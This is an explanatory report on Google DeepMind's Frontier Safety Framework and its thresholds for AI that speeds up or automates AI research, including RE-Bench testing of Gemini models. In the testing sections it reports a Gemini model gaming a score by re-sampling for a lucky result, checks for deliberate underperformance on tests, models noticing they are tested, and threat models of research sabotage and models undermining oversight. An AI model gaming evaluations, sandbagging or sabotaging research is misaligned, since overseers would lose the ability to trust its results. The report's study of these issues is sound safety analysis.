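# How Google DeepMind plans to respond when its AI models speed up or automate AI research

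## What the Frontier Safety Framework is and why AI research has its own thresholds

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a policy on severe risks from advanced AI models at Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that builds the Gemini models. It describes how the company plans to detect when a model has become capable of contributing to serious harm, and what it will do then. The policy covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and a combined category for machine learning research and development (ML R&D) and misalignment. ML R&D is the work of making AI models better, and misalignment is when a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

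A model that is good at machine learning research and development could help build its own successors. Google has set two thresholds for that ability. A model reaches the acceleration threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster, and the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities.

Google writes and revises the 20-page document and applies it to its own models. Its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic have comparable policies. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt one, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Much of the framework's wording is conditional ("may", "as appropriate"), and Google tells readers to expect substantial changes as its understanding improves. Google also argues that some of its safeguards do society much good only if other developers adopt them too.

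### The four editions

Google published version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. In the announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of existing models and aimed to have the policy fully working by early 2025. Version 1.0 already had two levels for ML R&D, one for speeding research up and one for automating it. Google classed both as misuse risks because its concern then was that malicious people would get hold of such a model.

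Version 2.0 followed on 4 February 2025. The announcement, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), emphasized stronger security, and the main change for AI research was that each of the two levels now carried a recommended grade of protection against theft. In the list of future work at the end of version 2.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google wrote that models reaching the ML R&D levels might call for measures beyond the two kinds in the policy, so that safety work and social institutions could keep adapting while AI development sped up. It was "actively researching" what those measures should be. The two editions since then omit this item and add no third kind of measure.

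Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 22 September 2025, moved ML R&D from the misuse chapter into its own chapter. It no longer uses a doubling of the pace of progress as its example of acceleration. It also extended a review previously required only before general public release to cover large-scale use of a model inside Google.

Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, merges the ML R&D and misalignment categories, adds a lower threshold to the merged category, and replaces "large scale" internal use with "high-risk" internal use. The wording of the acceleration and automation thresholds did not change. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 23 September that 3.1 was still the newest edition on Google DeepMind's list. Google has produced four editions in 23 months, so it is worth checking for a fifth before relying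 on the text.

### From training run to release

Which safeguard applies, and when, depends on where a model is in its life.

A model like Gemini is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the longest and usually the most expensive stage, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights until its predictions improve. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length, use tools and refuse certain requests. Throughout both stages, developers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test or use any of them.

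One pretraining run can yield many versions. Google DeepMind counts checkpoints and versions as the same model if their basic abilities stem mainly from the same foundational training run. Google promises a full assessment before a new model's first release outside the company. Later versions need another full assessment only if their abilities have risen enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

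Deployment means putting a model to use. An internal deployment is a release to Google employees only. Google calls it high-risk when the use could enable a severe threat, and gives building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D as examples. An external deployment is a release to anyone else, whether a few trusted testers or the general public. Google uses a separate term, "further development", for continuing to build a model.

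The policy has two kinds of mitigation, meaning measures that reduce risk. Security mitigations protect the model's weights from theft and tampering, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and train away its safeguards. They also guard against a model copying itself out of Google's systems. Deployment mitigations reduce risk from the model in use through safety training, monitoring of its actions, audits, and limits on the tools it can reach.

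### Critical levels, tracked levels and alerts

The policy's central term is the critical capability level (CCL). To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. A CCL therefore indicates how dangerous a model might be without mitigations. Google can still release a model that crosses a CCL, but it must show that mitigations have made the risk acceptable.

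Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for risks of "significant but not severe" harm. Google applies its process to them proportionately. Its glossary defines neither "significant" nor "severe", which leaves much to judgement. The TCL in the ML R&D and misalignment category concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can work out enough about its own circumstances, and evade basic oversight well enough, that without further safeguards Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

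Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. Models are tested at intervals and could cross a CCL between tests, so the alert has to come early. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model was above the alert threshold for cyber attacks but below the CCL. On ML R&D, it scored substantially below the alert threshold.

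### Why research ability counts as a danger

Google sets thresholds for AI research abilities because, if badly managed, they could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The danger is less obvious than with a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, because finding a better way to train other models harms nobody directly and people in the field would ordinarily call it useful. Google calls such abilities a cross-cutting risk factor, meaning that they make other routes to severe harm easier or faster, including those covered by the weapons and cyber thresholds.

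Google DeepMind has added to its reasons for giving AI research its own thresholds since 2024. Version 1.0 considered only proliferation, the risk that someone who obtained a strong research model could use it to build other models that do damage. For the lower of its two levels, the harm depended on whether AI models by then had abilities like those in the other danger categories. By version 3.0, Google DeepMind had added two reasons that apply even if nobody steals the model. Skill at AI research may be a sign that a model is better able to undermine human control, and it gives a developer an incentive to deploy the model more widely, which is itself riskier. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced that version, cited the model's potential for "undirected action" and the likelihood that developers would build such models into the process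 of making and releasing AI.

Google DeepMind's plans for AI research cover internal use of its models, which its plans for weapons and cyber mostly do not. For those misuse risks, it requires deployment mitigations only before external release, and it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address misuse by its own staff. A research model could do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, because it would normally be used to develop Google's next models. Google DeepMind therefore also requires deployment mitigations for high-risk internal use.

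Google has reclassified the subject accordingly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, lists ML R&D under "Loss of Control" in its contents. The two findings listed there are that AI research shows no significant end-to-end acceleration, and that some components of it are being automated while humans remain involved.

### Four ways it could go wrong

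The Gemini 3 Pro report briefly describes the threat models behind the ML R&D thresholds. A threat model describes how harm would come about, and Google DeepMind names four primary ones.

The original worry is that AI capable of doing AI research will proliferate and be misused. Such a model makes it easier for malicious actors to build dangerous AI of their own, and existing governance was not designed for this. A group that could never have hired a first-rate research team might get the equivalent by stealing the model, though it would still need computers to run the research on.

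Systemic dependence on untrusted systems concerns the developer's own reliance on AI. The more research a company hands to a model, the more it stands to lose if that model is misaligned, because a highly capable assistant could subtly subvert the work. Elsewhere in the report, Google lists three forms of sabotage it expects to matter: sabotage of code, research and decisions. It has argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm in these ways, so it tests for those abilities separately.

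Geopolitical and economic destabilisation could happen without any theft or model misbehaviour. If one company or country automates AI research well ahead of the others, the gap alone could unsettle relations between states or concentrate economic power. Securing the model weights would do little to prevent this, and would arguably help to keep the gap open.

The remaining threat model is that AI development could become too fast for human oversight and governance to steer, because they take time to respond. Here too, the models might work exactly as intended. Google set aside a similar problem in version 2.0 as one that may need more than security and deployment mitigations.

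Google notes that most of these scenarios involve well-resourced actors. It traces the scenarios to two related model abilities, accelerating AI research and automating it. The two abilities would probably appear together, but either one alone could raise some of the risks, so each has its own Critical Capability Level (CCL).

Google does not try to quantify any of this because, it says, the scenarios are abstract, uncertain and novel, with no historical data behind them. For its cyber work, by contrast, it studied more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years. It broke each attack into seven phases, asked one or two specialists per case what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably take over. Nobody can do the same for a runaway acceleration of AI research, because none has happened.

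The missing data cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the same report, Google says it also lacks historical and empirical data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, but it tries to estimate that harm anyway, reasoning that a rough magnitude helps to rank scenarios. The ML R&D scenarios are probably harder to estimate because they are more abstract. An expert can at least begin to estimate casualties from a pathogen, but it is much less clear what to count when "institutions fell behind".

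Google set the two ML R&D thresholds at levels that indicate, "in a holistic sense", a meaningful need for stronger mitigations. It seems reasonable that Google did not invent a figure for the harm, but without an estimate, outsiders cannot check whether those levels are too high or too low. They have to rely on Google's judgement and on internal research that the report only summarises.

### The process from test to decision

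In version 3.1, Google DeepMind describes a process that runs, for ML R&D, roughly as follows.

1. Google tests the model. The full set of tests and judgements is the critical capability assessment, and the one fixed point for it is before a new frontier model's first external deployment. For ML R&D, Google may also look at how much AI is speeding up its own research.
2. If the model crosses an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the CCL and what risk it poses, bringing in internal and outside experts as needed.
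3. That analysis feeds a response plan. Most plans centre on applying mitigations. If the risk remains acceptable and the model turns out to be far from the CCL, the plan may instead move the alert threshold.
4. Google applies security and deployment mitigations and estimates the risk that remains. For a model that has reached a CCL, it must add a safety case, a written argument that the severe risks are down to an acceptable level.
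5. An internal body, which Google calls only "the appropriate governance function", decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. External deployment and high-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached a CCL or TCL wait for that decision.

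## What the acceleration and automation thresholds say

Most of that process depends on whether a model has reached one of two thresholds. Google DeepMind says a model reaches the acceleration threshold when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress ends up "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation threshold when it "can fully automate the work" of any team of Google researchers who focus on improving AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Unlike the acceleration threshold, the automation threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on what has already happened.

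### How the wording changed

Google has rewritten both sentences twice since 2024.

| Edition | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly speed up research at a leading lab if widely deployed, for example by making algorithmic progress three times as fast | Could automate the whole AI R&D pipeline for "a fraction of human labor costs" |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress substantially faster "(e.g. 2x)" than in 2020–2024 | Can automate the whole pipeline "at a competitive cost", compared with humans who use AI tools |
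| 3.0 (September 2025) | "Has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress substantially faster than "historical rates" | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same as 3.0 | Same as 3.0 |

Google DeepMind made the biggest cuts in version 3.0, released in September 2025. Version 2.0 had covered a model that could substantially speed up AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024, whether or not anyone had used it that way. Google DeepMind removed the word "can", the figure and the years. Flynn and colleagues, announcing version 3.0, wrote that Google had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to identify the threats that most need strict governance, but they did not explain these cuts.

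The 2x figure was only an example, so Google had not committed to acting at exactly that point, but outsiders could infer from it roughly how big a change Google had in mind. The current glossary has no entry for "substantially", "historical rates" or "AI progress", and a reader can't tell whether 30% faster would meet the threshold.

(The move from three times to two times in version 2.0 looks like a lower bar, but it may not be. The 3x example was about algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. The 2x example was about AI progress as a whole, which also comes from bigger computers. Suppose half of all progress comes from better methods and half from more computing power. Then tripling the pace of algorithmic progress gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the two examples amount to the same thing.)

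### The acceleration threshold, phrase by phrase

"Has been used" is an odd way to define a capability level, because a CCL is meant to be a set of abilities and a history of use is not an ability. If Google trained two equally capable models and put only one of them to work on research, only that one could meet the definition as written, although the other would be just as dangerous to lose.

It is also unclear whose progress counts. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind mentioned a "cutting-edge lab" or other AI research groups, but the current wording doesn't specify anyone. Google probably has its own research mainly in mind, because Google DeepMind says it may judge whether a model has reached either threshold partly by its own progress at accelerating ML R&D. It reasons that most tests have to be conservative because outsiders may try much harder than Google's testers to get dangerous abilities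 out of a model. But nobody is likely to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than Google does, so if Google can't speed up its research with a model, someone who stole the model presumably couldn't either. That seems plausible, provided that Google is making full use of its own models.

The phrase "resulting in" means that the faster progress must come from using the model. If Google doubled its pace purely by building more data centres, that would not count. In practice, a better model, more chips and new staff may all arrive in the same year, and someone has to work out how much each contributed.

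The definition also refers to a single model, while Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows". If five successive models each make research 15% faster than it was before, the pace doubles (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), but most people wouldn't call any one model's contribution substantial. A sensible assessor would count the five steps together, though the text includes no instruction to do so.

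### The automation threshold, phrase by phrase

The word "can" makes this threshold easier to apply to a new model, because the model can qualify without Google handing a team's work over to it. The threshold is still demanding because it requires that the model be able to "fully automate" that work. A model that does 95% of what a team does doesn't qualify if it needs a person to choose the research questions or catch the occasional disastrous mistake.

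The word "any" could mean that the model can replace whichever team one picks, including the hardest to replace, or that there is at least one team it can replace. If some team at Google does mostly routine work, a model could meet the looser reading years before the stricter one. The stricter reading fits Google's reasoning better, because Google associates the threshold with being able to reach far more powerful capabilities in a short time, and replacing one routine team would hardly make that possible.

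Even on the strict reading, the current wording covers less than the "AI R&D pipeline" of the first two editions. A model could replace every capabilities team without taking over the jobs of coordinating the teams, deciding which projects get scarce computing power, or keeping the data centres running. The work a model has to automate also changes as teams adopt AI tools. If models write all the code, a team's remaining work is whatever models do badly.

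Google has relaxed the cost condition. Automation had to be much cheaper than human labour in version 1.0, and competitive with AI-assisted humans in version 2.0. Now it only has to cost about the same. Other things being equal, a model would reach the threshold sooner under the current wording. Google does not list which costs "all-inclusive" covers. Presumably the comparison is between salaries and overheads and the cost of the computing power to run the model.

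Some cost condition makes sense, because if a model needed $100 million of computing to replace a team that costs $10 million, Google could not afford to do much more research with it. But a condition based only on cost ignores speed. Suppose a model does a year of a team's work in a month, for three times the money. Google might gladly pay that, and its research would go much faster, but three times the cost would hardly count as "approximately comparable".

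### Speeding up research without replacing a team

A model can meet the acceleration threshold while falling well short of full automation. Suppose AI makes half of all research work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Work that used to take 1 unit of time now takes 0.5 for the unchanged half and 0.05 for the accelerated half, or 0.55 in total. Research as a whole is then about 1.8 times as fast (1/0.55). If every team has the same mix of work, Google has not fully automated any team.

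In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows what happens as the share grows.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2x | 1.25x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x |
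| 80% | 3.6x | 5x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 10x |
| 95% | 6.9x | 20x |
| 100% | 10x | no limit |

The right-hand column shows how the remaining human work limits the overall speed-up. If half the work still happens at human speed, even an infinitely fast model can at most double the pace of research. Raising the accelerated share from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum speed-up. If AI does its share of the work ten times faster, it would have to cover about 56% of the work to double the pace of research, and about 74% to triple it.

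Real research would probably speed up by less than the 1.8x in the example. If people have to check the model's output, and checking takes a tenth of the original time, the speedup drops to about 1.5x. AI progress may also speed up less than research does. If half of progress comes from extra computing power that arrives on its old schedule, making research 1.8 times as fast makes total progress only about 1.4 times as fast. It is unclear whether Google would call that substantial.

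A model can also meet the automation threshold without meeting the acceleration threshold. If it can replace a team, it has met the automation threshold, even if Google never uses it for that. If Google does use it, the speed-up may still be modest. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time waiting for experiments to run on a fixed stock of chips. Replacing its members with researchers who think instantly would make the team at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

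Partial automation is also where Google placed its own research in the Gemini 4 Argon report.

### Whether past acceleration can give a warning

Read literally, the acceleration threshold can't serve as a warning to Google about a new model, because a model that nobody has used yet can't have accelerated anything.

This matters most inside the company, where Google requires a safety case for high-risk uses, such as automating ML R&D, only once a model has reached a CCL. Suppose a new model would double the pace of research if Google used it, but can't yet replace whole teams. Before Google uses it, the model has not reached the acceleration threshold. Google could therefore begin the high-risk use without a safety case, and would need one only after research had sped up, which is what the safety case was meant to prepare for.

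Measurement adds a further delay, because a change in the pace of progress takes time to show up. If Google needed six months of data to be confident that the pace had doubled, a year's worth of progress at the old rate would have happened by then.

Google's safeguard against this is the alert threshold, which should go off before a model reaches the CCL. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said that the ML R&D alert might be based on evidence about its own acceleration rather than on test scores. Version 3.1 has a broader rule for every CCL, allowing test results, expert assessments and other information. An alert based on Google's own acceleration would still detect a speedup only after it had happened, though at a lower level. An alert at 1.3x, for example, might help if the pace then rose gradually, but it would help much less if one new model took Google from 1.1x to 2x. Tests of what a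 model can do don't have this problem, so the alert gives real warning only to the extent that Google relies on them.

If this year's model has doubled the pace of research, a more capable successor very likely can too, so Google would have strong reason to treat the successor as over the threshold from the start. The current wording doesn't require this, and if anything the text has moved further from doing so. Version 3.0 had Google determine whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL, while the corresponding conditions in version 3.1 apply once an assessment indicates that a model has reached one.

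It would be uncharitable to assume that Google will exploit this wording. Its staff may well read "has been used" as "has been or obviously would be". But version 2.0 covered both cases by including the words "can or", and it is hard to see what Google gained by deleting them.

### Which historical rates?

If progress is already speeding up, a comparison with "historical rates" depends on which years are used as the baseline. Suppose the pace rises by 30% every year. Progress is then always 1.3 times as fast as the year before, and an assessor who always uses last year as the baseline may never see a substantial acceleration. Compared with the starting year, the pace is 1.7 times as fast after two years, 2.2 times after three and 3.7 times after five. An assessor who uses a fixed baseline, such as 2020–2024, would see this acceleration.

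The best public attempt to measure such an acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, a rival of Google, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and had internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews.

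Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that "before" meant March 2024 to October 2025. That baseline overlaps with the 2020–2024 period in Google's version 2.0 by less than a year. If AI was already helping researchers noticeably by 2025, including that year in the baseline makes the later acceleration look smaller than it would against a period without such help.

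Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its old level. Whether the acceleration passes a 2x test depends on whether the test counts all of it or only AI's part.

Anthropic has tried to settle both points in its own policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 edition sets the threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI was contributing much to AI research. The increase has to be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic counts expected as well as observed progress, so the threshold can apply before the acceleration has happened.

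### The case for a loose definition, and the case against

Google could fairly reply that there is no agreed measure of AI progress. METR had far better access than most outsiders get, yet its estimate for Anthropic still ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, Lorica reports. The estimate falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A company could therefore be above or below a threshold of exactly 2x on the same data, depending on which analysis it chose.

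In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A numerical threshold that seems reasonable this year could be meaningless next year if the benchmarks behind it no longer distinguish between models. A loose definition lets Google weigh the best evidence available at the time and act at 1.5x if that turns out to be alarming.

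The same vagueness also lets Google not act at 3x. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the policies of twelve companies, found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that combined the best practices its peers already follow would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could make clearer commitments. The vagueness matters more at Google because its policy relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability, as *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out.

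The difficulty of measuring progress is a decent reason not to set a single hard number, but a much weaker reason for the other cuts. Google could admit that it can't measure progress precisely and still say which years it is comparing with, whose progress it means, and whether a model that clearly could accelerate research counts before anyone has used it. It could also give a rough figure, as it did in version 2.0, and explain why whenever it departs from that figure.

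A rough figure is useful even when the evidence is as noisy as METR's. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted report, compared that report with Anthropic's definition and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its threshold already. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra and Anthropic may disagree about the evidence, but they are judging it against the same threshold. Anyone who tried to make the same comparison for Google would first have to guess what Google means by "substantially".

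## How Google tests whether a model has reached the thresholds

Because the definitions are so loose, a lot depends on what Google tests and when. Google DeepMind sets a fixed time only for the full assessment, which it does before a new model's first external deployment.

### The schedule

The full assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test for the specific ways Google thinks a model could contribute to severe harm. For ML R&D, these evaluations use research and engineering tasks. Google tries to test the kind of system people are likely to build with the model, so it adds scaffolding (software that lets a model run commands, make plans and try again) and gives the model extra computing power to reason with. It then considers the results alongside other evidence, such as outside evaluations and what it has learned from models already on the market.

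Google can give a new model to a small number of trusted external testers without this assessment. To approve such a release, its governance function must decide that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL or TCL. The exemption seems sensible, since outside safety testers need access to a model before they can test it. But Google doesn't set a maximum number of testers. Its glossary only describes such releases as small, private and limited to particular groups or organisations.

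Later versions of a model get a lighter check first. When a post-training run finishes, Google compares various checkpoints with the last one that had a full assessment. It looks at where the new version came from, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run shortened early warning evaluations. Google uses these checks to decide whether the gain is material enough to call for another full assessment.

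Google is right to compare each new version with the last fully assessed checkpoint rather than with the previous version. Suppose Google fully assesses one version and then releases five more, each 5% better than the one before. No single step looks material, but the last version is 28% better than the one Google assessed (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

The lighter check matters a good deal because Google releases new versions so often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the documents that describe each model and its test results. The cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. Google assessed 3.7 Flash under version 3.1 of the framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no material gain over 3.7 Flash in any of the framework's domains, so Google relied on the 3.7 results and concluded that 3.8 was "also unlikely" to reach any threshold.

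On the same page, Google advertises 3.8 Flash as better at software engineering and agentic office work. A lot of AI research is software engineering, so it would help to know how Google decided that this improvement wasn't material for ML R&D. The gain may well have been too small to matter, or it may have come on tasks unlike research. But Google DeepMind doesn't state the size of the gain in the safety section, or how large a gain would have triggered a new assessment.

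### How the schedule has changed

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time their effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, regardless of when it released them. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. For example, using twice the computation with an algorithm three times as efficient counts as a sixfold rise. Fine-tuning is further training of a model after pretraining.

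If effective compute rose tenfold a year, it would grow sixfold about every nine months (log 6 / log 10 ≈ 0.78 years), and each sixfold increase would make a test due. Fine-tuning would make one due every three months. Tests would come due as models grew, even if Google had no plans to release them. By version 3.0, a model's first external deployment triggered the full set of tests.

The change has some merit, because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A new post-training method might make a model much better at research with very little extra computation. Google now looks for gains in ability directly, but it has given up a schedule that outsiders could have roughly followed by watching the models grow.

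Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) still says that Google evaluates models "at a fixed cadence" and also whenever it detects a significant jump in capability. Google relies on what it calls a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL.

That assumption holds only if

gap between alert threshold and CCL > progress per month × months between tests

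and the thresholds for AI research make this harder to satisfy than the others do. If AI starts to speed up AI research, progress per month rises, and a gap that was wide enough last year may no longer be. Google DeepMind allows for this by saying that it may test more often, or adjust the alert threshold, if progress gets too fast for the buffer. It doesn't publish the interval between tests or the size of the gap, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is still wide enough.

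### RE-Bench

Google's main test of AI research ability has been RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), which Wijk and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its seven machine learning research tasks each take a human engineer several hours. In one, Optimize LLM Foundry, the model gets a script for fine-tuning a language model and has to make the script run faster. Scores are relative to a human-written solution, which scores 1.

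For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran the benchmark as follows.

1. It dropped two tasks that need internet access, which left five.
2. It connected the model to METR's scaffold, with minimal changes, so that the model could work as an agent.
3. It modelled a total of 32 hours on each task, split into 16 attempts of two hours.
4. It took the best score from the 16 attempts. To see how much this depended on luck, it actually ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew samples of 16 from them, and recorded the best score in each sample.

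Google used the average score for only one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, because the agent can't see its scores on that task and so would have no way to pick out its best attempt.

Taking the best of 16 attempts makes a model look more capable than a typical attempt would. If a model has a 10% chance of finding a good solution on each independent attempt, it will find at least one in 16 attempts about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). For a safety test, it is better to overestimate a model's ability than to underestimate it. A lab might also use the model this way, running many attempts at once and keeping the best. But this only works when the lab can tell which attempt is best, and in a lot of research that takes a long time.

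The automation threshold also has a cost condition, but the RE-Bench scores don't measure cost. They show how well the model did within a time limit. A model could match the human solution on every task and still be too expensive to replace a team, or it could do slightly worse and cost far less.

A low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly to avoid looking dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind searched the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts for sandbagging, by hand and with automated checks, and found none. In some transcripts, however, the model was clearly aware that it was in an artificial environment. This awareness could become a bigger problem with newer models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model can correctly recognise when it is being tested, although it couldn't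 get around the test's restrictions.

Scores can also be too high. In one RE-Bench attempt, Gemini 3 Pro used its remaining time to request another score, to "perhaps get a lucky low validation loss". (Validation loss measures a model's errors on data held back from training, so lower is better.) Google gives this as an example of reward hacking, in which a model tries to score well without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Taking the best of many attempts increases the effect of this kind of luck.

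### Results before Gemini 4

According to the AI Agent Index, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench in 2025 and concluded that it was below the two thresholds then in force, "autonomy" and "uplift". No later model in the table has reached the alert threshold for AI research either.

| Model | Evidence on AI research | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | RE-Bench | Below both thresholds |
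| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | RE-Bench average of 1.04 | "Substantially below" the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | RE-Bench average of 1.27 | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Completes individual coding tasks, but can't chain them into a research project without human help | Below the alert threshold |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | No material gain over 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach either threshold |

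Gemini 3 Pro scored about the same as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks. On the other two, the Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, it scored roughly twice as high.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was scored in Deep Think mode, which gives it longer to reason, so part of the rise from 1.04 to 1.27 may come from extra thinking time rather than a better model. On Optimize LLM Foundry, Google DeepMind reports that the model cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47. The human solution took 94 seconds, so Google describes the model's result as double the human baseline. If that result counted as a score of 2 in the average, and Google used the same five tasks as before, the model averaged about 1.09 on the other four, slightly better than the human solutions.

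Google has not given the alert threshold as a number, but it must have been above 1.27 in February 2026. A model can therefore beat the human solutions by a quarter without triggering the alert, which may seem odd for an early warning. Google would presumably respond that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do. A model could be excellent at the benchmark's self-contained tasks, which take hours, but hopeless at deciding which problems are worth months of a research team's work.

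But if good scores on RE-Bench are weak evidence of an ability to do real research, it is hard to know where to set the alert threshold. Google DeepMind argued that "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low", the model was unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully. That argument is reasonable for a model that scores 0.3 but much weaker for one that scores 1.04, as Gemini 3 Pro did, unless "low" means low compared with an alert threshold that nobody outside Google can see.

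Google also used RE-Bench to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the acceleration threshold. It reasoned that the model was below the alert threshold for automation and was therefore "not yet capable of substantially accelerating the rate of AI progress". The acceleration threshold is defined by whether a model *has been used* to accelerate progress, but Google seems to have taken the more sensible reading and assessed whether the model could do so. This partly addresses the worry that Google would wait for the acceleration to happen first.

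The inference itself is shakier, because a model can speed up research a lot without being able to replace a team, as in the earlier example in which AI speeds up only half the work. The August result for Gemini 3.7 Flash has the same weakness. Google DeepMind found that the model needs human help to turn separate tasks into a research project, and used this one finding to rule out its having reached the alert threshold for either acceleration or automation. The finding is good evidence against full automation but much weaker evidence against acceleration, since a researcher who hands over every individual coding task may run far more experiments while still doing all the work of combining those tasks into a project.

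When Google can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model accordingly and applies mitigations in case it has. Google didn't give any of the models in the table this label for AI research.

For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers looked at a different danger, that the model could sabotage AI research it was supposed to be doing. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models, but it didn't consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. They concluded that it probably couldn't cause a catastrophe this way on its own when used inside a company, and Google's specialists agreed. The results help show how far Google could trust the model with research, but they don't measure how much it would speed research up.

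### Evidence from Google's own research

Google says it looks at its own research speed because nobody else is likely to work harder at using AI for ML R&D. The limits of RE-Bench suggest another reason, which is that Google can directly observe whether its own teams finish research projects sooner, counting the time they spend waiting for chips and checking the model's work. A benchmark can't show this, although it can show that a model writes faster code in a two-hour attempt.

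Google DeepMind says only that it "may use" such evidence in addition to tests, and doesn't specify what it would measure. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of what it could measure and how uncertain the results can be.

Hardly anyone outside the company can check this kind of evidence, whereas other researchers can at least run RE-Bench on a released model. As with the acceleration threshold itself, the evidence is also available only after Google's researchers have started using the model, while benchmark results can come earlier.

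### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, calling it a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Its model card is dated 13 October, and on 23 November Argon was still the only Gemini 4 model on Google DeepMind's list.

Google DeepMind's safety report on Argon, also from October, covers AI research in two sections. Section 3.4.1 assesses the model against the CCLs and the TCL. Section 3.4.2 is a separate "holistic assessment" of the risks from ML R&D, and it contains the two findings mentioned earlier, that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. For Gemini 3 Pro, by contrast, the published case on acceleration was based on a benchmark score.

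The findings are broadly consistent. "End-to-end" presumably means the whole process, from choosing an idea to having a better model, and by Amdahl's law the steps that people still do limit how much faster the whole process can get.

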